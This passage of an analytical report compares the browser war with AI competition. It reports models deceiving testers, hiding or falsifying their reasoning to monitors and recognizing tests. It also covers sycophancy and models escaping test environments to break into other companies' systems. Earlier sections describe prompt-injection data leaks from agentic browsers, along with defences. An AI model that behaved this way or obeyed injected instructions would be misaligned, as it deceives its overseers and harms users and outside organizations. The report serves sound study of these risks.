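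Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. OpenAI had a point, since the injected instruction was simplified, but the agent did take data from one site and pass it to another. According to a later University of Washington news article, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

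In the same article, Roesner, judging from outside the companies, said that they were releasing these browsers because they were "under competitive pressure". The antitrust case made Microsoft's internal presentations public, but no comparable documents yet show why OpenAI or Perplexity released a browser when they did.

### How often the attacks work

When Anthropic released Claude for Chrome to a small group in August 2025, it reported that 23.6 percent of attacks in a set of 123 tests had succeeded without safeguards, and 11.2 percent with them. Willison called the lower figure "catastrophic". In November, Anthropic reported that about 1 percent of attacks succeeded against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a different test.

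A 1 percent failure rate would be excellent if failures were accidents, but an attacker can plant the same message in many places. If 100,000 agents read the message and 1 percent obey it, the attacker has 1,000 victims. Attackers can also keep rewording a message until it works.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. In each run, the agent first did a task on a page with private information, such as an insurance account. It then visited a second site, where the researchers had planted an instruction to reveal that information. The researchers combined ten kinds of private page with five kinds of hostile page and ran each combination three times on Comet and Atlas. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second site.

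Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leak rate depended heavily on how much of the page the attacker controlled. Atlas leaked the data in 29 of 30 runs when the hostile page imitated a Google form, which an attacker can write entirely, and in 12 of 30 when it imitated the software site GitHub, where an attacker can only post comments and reports.

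Comet refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple instruction in February, but the Comet results show that it often followed a more carefully written one.

Rewording the malicious instruction also made a large difference. In BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, an instruction written by a person got the agent to put insurance data on a page imitating Reddit in 7 percent of runs. The rate was 53 percent after another AI model had repeatedly tested and rewritten the instruction. A low rate in one test may therefore be due more to weak attacks than to a secure agent.

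These percentages don't measure the danger of ordinary browsing, because almost all the pages were artificial, every run included an attack, and the private information was already in the agent's conversation. When Wang and colleagues removed the planted instructions from the second page, the agent leaked nothing. But it did leak data without an attacker when the private page was embedded in the page the user asked it to summarize.

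### What it would cost to separate the sites again

Trail of Bits proposed extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every site and file whose text had entered the conversation, and the list would determine what the agent could do:

- With nothing on the list, the agent can contact any site.
- With one site on the list, it can contact only that site.
- With two or more, it can contact none, because nobody can tell which one influenced the model.

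This rule would stop the theft from the mailbox, because the hostile page would be on the list first and the agent could not then open the webmail site. But it would also block a user's request to find a flight confirmation in their email and add the flight to a calendar on another site. Such errands are much of the reason to want an agentic browser.

Other protections have similar drawbacks. A browser could run the agent in a separate window without the user's cookies, but then the agent couldn't use any account until the user logged in again. It could show the user all the text the model is about to read, but few people would check a long document, and Trail of Bits warned of "security theater".

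Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, a less strict version for BrowserOS. It labels each piece of information with the site it came from, and the label stays attached when the agent rewrites the information. If the agent has read a flight number in the user's email and is about to put "arriving on Tuesday" on Reddit, the browser detects the email label, stops and asks the user. In their tests, SOPGuard reduced leaks to zero, added only 2 to 6 percent to the running time and had no statistically clear effect on how well the agent did its tasks.

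The figure of zero depends on users refusing harmful requests. People using an agent for tasks that involve several sites would see many harmless requests and might approve a harmful one out of habit. Dean and colleagues had the same worry about Java in 1996, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite later studies in which people often failed to notice or act on security warnings.

A more ambitious design, CaMeL, uses two models: one plans the task from the user's request alone and never reads a web page, while the other reads the pages but has no tools. Ordinary software checks where each piece of data came from before the agent uses it. Trail of Bits considered this promising but still a research project. It also suits some tasks better than others, because an agent that plans everything in advance can't easily change its plan when it reads something unexpected.

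### Released with the problem open

Perplexity released Comet in July 2025. The following month, Brave, a competing browser maker, showed that text in a Reddit post could make Comet collect the user's email address and a login code from Gmail. Perplexity tried to fix the flaw, but Brave later reported a way around the fix. OpenAI released Atlas two months after Brave's report, so it could see from Comet that Atlas was likely to face similar attacks.

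OpenAI did prevent Atlas's agent from running code in the browser, downloading files or using saved passwords. Users could also choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent had no access to their accounts. On sensitive sites, a "watch mode" was supposed to pause the agent whenever the user looked away from the tab, but when Willison tried this on GitHub and a banking site, the agent carried on. According to Fortune (2025), several researchers soon showed that they could manipulate the agent with a few words hidden in a Google document or a clipboard link.

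OpenAI also trained an AI model to attack its agent with prompt injections. The model proposes an injection, receives a simulation of how the agent would respond, and uses the result to improve its next attempt. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In December 2025 it gave all Atlas users a version of the agent trained against a newly discovered kind of attack.

OpenAI says it began working on defences long before it released Atlas, which counts somewhat against the expectation that serious safety spending follows visible harm. The early work did not solve the problem, though, since Wang and colleagues obtained their 66 percent from Atlas with a model newer than that update.

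Security companies kept finding similar attacks through the summer of 2026. In June, LayerX reported that it could get passwords and other credentials from AI browsers by presenting the request as part of a game. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) listed Atlas and Comet among the affected products. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reported that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data and that most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem.

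In July, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, all through what *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes as the same flaw. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reported that Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on five agentic browsers in August, including Edge with Copilot, and that some vendors declined to patch it. Companies like LayerX and Zenity sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to publicize them. Their demonstrations are good evidence that the flaw remains, but not that criminals often use it.

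#### Muse and Dots

In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI both released agents that keep working when the user is away. Meta's Muse came first. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Meta engineer Tarek Sheasha explains at length how the agent works, to help people judge how far to trust it.

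Within three weeks, Meta was strengthening Muse's warnings because an outside researcher had found a flaw that put personal data at risk, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse also agreed to sell a man's goods on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup without him realizing anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. As far as the report shows, nobody had attacked the agent. A person can lose control of an agent just by giving it broader permissions than they intended.

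OpenAI announced its own version, Dots, on 29 September, three weeks after Muse. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) noted that the announcement came less than a day after OpenAI delayed a new model over safety concerns. Dots used an existing model rather than the delayed one. Three weeks is too short to build such a product, so Muse can't have prompted OpenAI to start work on Dots, though it may have affected when OpenAI released it.

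Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. Users can write rules about what it may do, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The cloud computer keeps a misled agent away from the files on the user's laptop, but it doesn't by itself protect the accounts the user has connected to the agent, which may matter more.

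On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers and let the agents sign in to websites with saved logins, once the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that the model never receives the password when the user logs in through the password manager 1Password. The agent then stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it.

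Hiding the password keeps attackers from stealing it, but an attacker who can direct an agent that is already signed in may not need it. The Chaos Computer Club's ActiveX control likewise added a hidden payment without learning the customer's codes. OpenAI's separate check might catch such an action, depending on how well it distinguishes the user's wishes from an attacker's.

OpenAI has also relaxed one of its limits. In October 2025, Atlas's agent could not use saved passwords, but fourteen months later a dot can use them with permission. Although the defences improved in between, OpenAI still describes the underlying risk as unsolved.

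### Closer to ActiveX than to JavaScript

Agentic browsers fit well with the expectation that companies ship features with known flaws. Perplexity, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let agents act on websites while prompt injection had no reliable fix. The nearest precedent from the browser war is ActiveX, because Microsoft also knew the danger and relied on warnings and requests for permission to protect people.

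AI companies have generally been more open about the danger than browser makers were. Anthropic spent most of its announcement of Claude for Chrome on the risks and published its failure rates. Google warns in its guidance for WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents, that attackers can manipulate agents through those tools (Montti, 2026, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*). However, a warning that every agent is vulnerable doesn't help a customer find the safest one. Each company measures safety in its own way, so buyers still can't easily tell which agents are safer, much like the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, who can't tell good cars from bad ones.

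Companies also chose different limits. In February 2026, Mozilla, Brave and Microsoft offered browser agents that could not type into pages, although competitors' agents could. This is an exception to the expectation, but caution may not have been the only reason for it, since a smaller company such as Brave might have been behind. Google's agent gained the ability to type while Roesner and Kohlbrenner were still running their tests.

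Competition probably explains the weak separation between sites better than it explains prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix, however long companies wait. Browser makers had kept sites apart for thirty years, and several companies gave up that separation when they added agents. Five university researchers had a working replacement for it in an open-source browser within eight months of Atlas's release. The replacement might be harder to build into a product with millions of users. It would also interrupt users more often, and companies competing on convenience have reason to avoid that.

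## Do AI developers release models before their safety work is done?

AI models can also do harm without prompt injection. A model may deceive the people it works for, take steps that nobody asked for, or help a criminal break into a network or make a weapon. Frontier AI developers test for these problems before releasing a model. In 2025, testers of OpenAI's models complained that they had too little time, and several companies released models before publishing any safety results. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model for safety reasons, though both kept releasing others quickly.

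### What testing involves

Companies test both what a new model can do and what it tends to do. To measure a dangerous ability, testers usually switch off the model's safeguards and give it difficult tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. They compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and how it will respond.

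In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards but did not rule out a release, and the company launched Astra that month.

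A model's tendencies are harder to test because it may behave better when it recognizes a test. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real programmer to accept harmful code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because their training had improved or because they recognized the test.

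One way around the problem is to test a model on past conversations, which look more like ordinary use. OpenAI does this but can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The test would probably miss a harmful behaviour that occurs once in 400,000 messages, which would happen 2,500 times a day on a service that handles a billion messages a day.

Companies also learn from letting their own staff use a model first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for long periods. The model did things that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

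#### What "done" could mean

In aviation and nuclear power, companies write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 that developers should have similar documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model with good test results may only have learned to do well on the tests.

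Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how difficult such an argument is. Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that it has not noticed. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic supports its claim with four arguments, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the new ones, but each alone supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

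Combining several weak checks can work if they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss a hidden fault 30 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. That figure rises to 30 percent if they all fail because the model recognizes tests. Anthropic lists this risk of shared failure among the report's limitations, since its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

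Nobody can yet certify that a frontier model is safe. A more practical standard is whether the developer finished its planned tests, added the safeguards its own policy requires and published the results in time for customers to use them. This standard is low, because each company writes its own policy, but outsiders can check parts of it.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had worked on GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, and one recalled that they found some dangerous abilities only two months in. Some testers of o3, a newer model, got less than a week. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and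 that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation may well explain part of the difference. A computer can run thousands of fixed questions overnight, but it is less of a substitute for the weeks a person spends working out which questions to ask. The GPT-4 tester's recollection suggests those weeks mattered.

Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered people and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. According to the company's account, the automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It trusted the favourable results and later called that the wrong decision.

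OpenAI's account does not mention a rival's release, so the sycophancy episode is better evidence of poor judgement than of a race. The episode also supports Anderson's view that customers often can't judge quality, because the people in the trial seemed to prefer the worse version.

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a report that comes out with a new model. In 2025 several cards were late or missing:

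- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, labelled experimental, and published a card about three weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and its card in August.

A late model card doesn't prove that the testing was late, since a company may have done the tests and not written them up. But the first customers had to decide whether to use the model without knowing the results.

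The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, compares companies in its AI Safety Index. For the Winter 2025 edition, published that December, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. A panel of eight experts graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company received more than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

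These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company scores badly whatever it does in private. The grades also don't show why a company scored badly. All eight companies face competition, but their grades differ a good deal, so a company's own choices must matter too.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

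A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's unprotected model, another company protects few people by refusing the same request. But this argument applies only to harms that a criminal could cause equally well with either model. A model that escapes its developer's control is an additional danger, however many others have already escaped. The clause also lets one careless company weaken the obligations of a more careful one, as in the race model.

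Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, already had a similar clause in 2024. The policy's central promise was to pause if the company could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead.

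Kaplan's explanation is some of the most direct evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because he is a senior executive and cited rivals as the reason for weakening a commitment. But it doesn't show that Anthropic has since released a model that the old policy would have stopped.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the change among Anthropic's actions that he thought conflicted with its concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company has far more influence on the industry's standards if it is at the frontier, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

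But this strategy gives a safety-minded company a reason to race. If influence depends on being at the frontier, a long pause endangers the company's influence as well as its profits. Amodei could reply, probably correctly, that a company can't raise anyone's standards if nobody imitates it. The strategy is still hard to test, because Anthropic would release models quickly whether it wanted influence or only revenue.

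### Models that companies held back

In April 2026, two months after changing its policy, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organizations access so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

Many customers would have paid for Mythos, so delaying it probably cost Anthropic money. Amodei listed the delay among several costly safety measures, along with strict filters against biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to adopt several of them.

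OpenAI slowed down after a failure in the summer of 2026, when its models broke out of a test environment during internal hacking tests and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave this incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability as reasons for stronger safeguards. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing. That is a substantial amount for a company short of computing power, and OpenAI committed to it after visible harm, as Anderson's cash machine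 example would suggest.

The pause did not stop new releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this pace "breakneck". On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them.

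Nothing in the browser war closely resembles a company cancelling its flagship product because of how it behaved in tests. The cancellation is evidence against the expectation that rivals ship known flaws. However, the company also had a commercial reason to cancel, since businesses don't want a model that lies and acts without permission. Caution and commercial interest conflicted more in the case of Mythos Preview, because customers wanted the same ability that made it dangerous.

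The delay was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. That isn't long to confirm that a model has stopped deceiving people, especially when it may recognize when it is being tested. If OpenAI had fixed the problem by then, it was an excellent result.

The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI trains models in an environment without internet access and automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). These measures can contain a misbehaving model if a person or monitoring system detects the problem in time.

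### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has written a series of reviews of Anthropic's reports. The first covered a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

In its next report, in August, which covered the period up to July, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for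 confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. If models are safe because they are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, then every gain in capability makes them less safe unless control improves too, and AI developers compete on capability. Browsers with weak security, by contrast, did not become better at attacking their own users with each new version.

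For this review, METR worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what METR wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Later reviews involved more access but also more secrecy. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

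METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a related study published the same day, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Here competition directly affected safety work, because outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence. The redactions may still be defensible, because publishing a method that makes AI research faster would help Anthropic's rivals and speed up a race that Anthropic now says is too fast.

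### Warnings from staff

Several employees of AI developers made their concerns public in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. Digital Market Reports quoted him as calling its culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

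*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

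Such reports can't show how common these doubts are, because worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. The sources are also anonymous, so readers can't tell which of them had seen the test results. But many employees have a reason to stay quiet, because they own shares in their company and lose money if it slows down. Robinson's departure matters especially to the question of release because he had worked on the documents in which OpenAI explains its safety decisions.

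The employees' doubts also suggest that the companies are not releasing everything they have. According to Mills, both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

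### The risks of an unreleased model

An AI model can do harm before its release because its developer may already be using it to write code, run experiments or test other systems, whereas an unfinished version of Navigator endangered nobody while it stayed at Netscape. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to see the full extent of their hacking ability, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

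Anthropic had similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had misconfigured the tests, and Claude did have internet access.

Keeping a model internal protects the public in some ways. Criminals can't rent it, a mistake affects fewer people than it would in a product with millions of users, and the developer can watch every task. But a model inside a frontier AI company may have access to the code and computers the company uses to build its next model, and outsiders have less chance to find its faults. METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.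 The four companies' participation is a good sign, but a voluntary study depends on their continued willingness.

Mills reports that some insiders now favor keeping the strongest models inside the companies permanently and selling only products built with them. Companies would still compete to build those models, but not to release them. They might compete even harder if a new model's main use is to speed up the company's own research. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

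### Competition, immature science or ordinary mistakes?

Some failures before a release aren't signs of a race. Anthropic's four accidents came from a wrong setting in tests built by the same outside partner. The company's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but it overlooked a set of tests. After finding the fourth, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. According to ai.rud.is, it had also gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. A company with no rivals could make mistakes like these, though one with more time might have caught them sooner.

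Immature science, rather than speed, explains other failures, where extra months of testing would not have revealed the problem. A model that behaves well only because it recognizes tests is probably an example. But immature science can't explain why testers got days instead of months.

The evidence that competition played a part is strongest where a company made a deliberate choice about time or promises. The Financial Times' sources described pressure to release, OpenAI wrote a clause about rivals into its framework, and Kaplan cited competitors as a reason for dropping Anthropic's promise to pause. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute.

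Executives have an interest in blaming competition, because doing so makes their company's choices look unavoidable and strengthens the case for rules that would also slow its rivals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that a race for market share is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it at the time. Being ahead may not have made caution much easier, though, since recent leads in AI have lasted only weeks.

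Internal documents would be better evidence than public statements. If a schedule showed that a company shortened a planned test after a rival announced a release date, it would be hard to deny that competition was the reason. Records of longer tests when the company was comfortably ahead would support the same conclusion. As with agentic browsers, no such documents are public yet.

An agreement among companies would provide another test. OpenAI recently proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards work before training models beyond agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's argument that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and notes that OpenAI said its own pause put it at this disadvantage. If companies tested for longer once their rivals had to do the same, competition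 had probably been hurrying them. If longer testing still missed serious faults, better methods would matter more than extra time.

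## What made browsers safer, and could AI be repaired the same way?

Browsers became much safer, but Microsoft began serious work on security only after Netscape had lost. The attacks that prompted that work hit servers harder than browsers.

### From worms to Firefox

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. The internet research group CAIDA counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours. Nimda, which followed in September, attacked browsers as well as servers. It added a script to the pages on infected servers, and when someone opened one of those pages in an unpatched copy of Explorer, the browser downloaded the worm and ran it. Microsoft had published a patch for Code Red's flaw a month before the attack, and one for the browser flaw almost six months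 before Nimda, but a great many people had not installed them.

Nimda threatened Microsoft's sales as well as its reputation. Within days, Gartner, which advises large companies on technology, told businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. The obvious alternative was Apache, a free program that already ran most websites.

On 15 January 2002 Gates sent every Microsoft employee a memo, printed in full by The Register, about what he called Trustworthy Computing. He wrote that they should now put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they had to choose. His reason was partly commercial. Microsoft was about to launch .NET, a platform for business software, and Redmond Magazine's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002) quotes his warning that people would otherwise be unwilling or unable to use the company's other work. According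 to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, 7,000 Microsoft programmers were to stop development that February for security training.

There were good reasons to doubt Gates. This was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, according to *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002), though Cherry thought it more likely to succeed because it came from the top. An analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) was surprised that Microsoft was only now hearing complaints its customers had been making loudly for some time. He thought the company had patched one program after another without rethinking the design that let attackers in.

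Microsoft changed how it wrote software by developing the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of checks that programmers carry out from design to release. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022) reports that other product teams at first complained that the process suited only Windows.

Explorer's users saw little benefit for the first few years. In June 2004 attackers broke into websites that ran on Microsoft's server software and added a script to the pages. The pages then infected visitors who used Explorer with a program that recorded what they typed, including bank passwords. Microsoft had no patch for one of the flaws involved, and the US government's computer emergency team listed using a different browser as one way to reduce the risk.

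That August, Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2. It turned on a firewall, which blocks unrequested connections from the internet, and pressed users to accept automatic updates. It also stopped web pages from offering to install ActiveX controls until the user clicked a bar at the top of the window. These changes broke some programs and websites, so some companies delayed the update. Microsoft had spent years avoiding such breakage, so its willingness to cause some is better evidence than the memo that its priorities had changed.

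#### Days without a patch

Several people counted how long browser users went without a fix for a known flaw. Schneier on Security's *Internet Explorer Sucks* reports a count of the days in 2004 when a browser had a publicly announced flaw that attackers could exploit remotely and its maker had not yet patched.

Brian Krebs, then at the Washington Post, used a stricter definition for 2006, counting only days when working attack code for a critical, unpatched flaw was publicly available, according to TaoSecurity's *Brian Krebs on Internet Explorer Vulnerability Window* (2007). Internet Explorer had 284 such days. On at least 98 of them, criminals were already using such a flaw to steal personal and financial data, according to iTnews' *Internet Explorer 'unsafe' for 284 days in 2006*.

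| Year | What the count covers | Explorer | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Days with a publicly known, remotely exploitable flaw and no patch | All but 7 days | 56 days, of which 30 affected only Macs |
| 2006 | Days with public attack code for an unpatched critical flaw | 284 days | 9 days |

The 2004 figure is the best available test of whether the browser war caused Explorer's insecurity. From 2002 until that summer, Explorer had about 95 percent of users and no serious rival. Its security should have recovered in that time if competition had been the main problem, but it hadn't. Some of the flaws were probably left over from the race, and attackers had the most to gain from targeting the most popular browser. But Microsoft had the money and the time to fix the flaws. Anderson's explanation, that customers can't judge security and others suffer much of the harm, fits those years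 better than rivalry does.

Firefox had bugs too. The security company Symantec counted 47 flaws in Mozilla's browsers in the first half of 2006, but eWeek's *IE More Secure Than Firefox?* pointed out that Mozilla left its users exposed for one day on average and Microsoft for nine. Some news stories took the number of flaws as a sign that Explorer was safer.

Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004, without support for ActiveX. Three months later, at a security conference, Gates announced the first new version of Internet Explorer since 2001. It came out in 2006, and the edition for Windows Vista ran with reduced permissions. Google restricted permissions further in Chrome, which it released in 2008.

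### Why sandboxes and updates limit the damage

Chrome divides its work among several processes, which are running programs that the operating system keeps apart. One kind, the renderer, reads the page, draws it and runs its scripts. This is the most dangerous work, because the page may come from anyone, so Chrome gives the renderer almost no permissions. An attack then goes like this:

1. A hostile page exploits a bug in the renderer and takes control of it.
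2. The attacker's code tries to open a file or install a program, and the operating system refuses.
3. The code can still send requests to the main browser process, which checks them. To get further, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the main process or in the operating system.

The sandbox leaves the first bug in place but makes it much less useful to an attacker. A renderer gets nothing without a specific permission, as Dean and colleagues recommended for Java in 1996.

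The first version of this sandbox protected the user's files better than their online accounts. Pages from different sites could share a renderer, so an attacker who controlled it might still read another site's data. Google did not start separating sites more strictly for most desktop users until 2018, after researchers found processor flaws that made such theft easier.

A sandbox also cannot stop an attacker who finds enough flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks, most of them with several steps, that an unreleased model worked out. One let an attacker run code through Chrome after a single click. Another began with a click in Safari.

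Code Red and Nimda showed that a patch protects nobody until people install it, a problem that automatic updates address. Chrome downloads new versions in the background and switches to them when the user restarts it. In 2009 Thomas Duebendorfer of Google and Stefan Frei of ETH Zurich compared how quickly people moved to a new release. After three weeks, 97 percent of Chrome users had it, compared with 85 percent of Firefox users, 53 percent of Safari users and 24 percent of Opera users. Duebendorfer worked for Chrome's maker, but the difference is large and matches how much effort each browser required to update. Updates still do nothing about a flaw that the browser's maker hasn't found or fixed.

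### Which force did the work?

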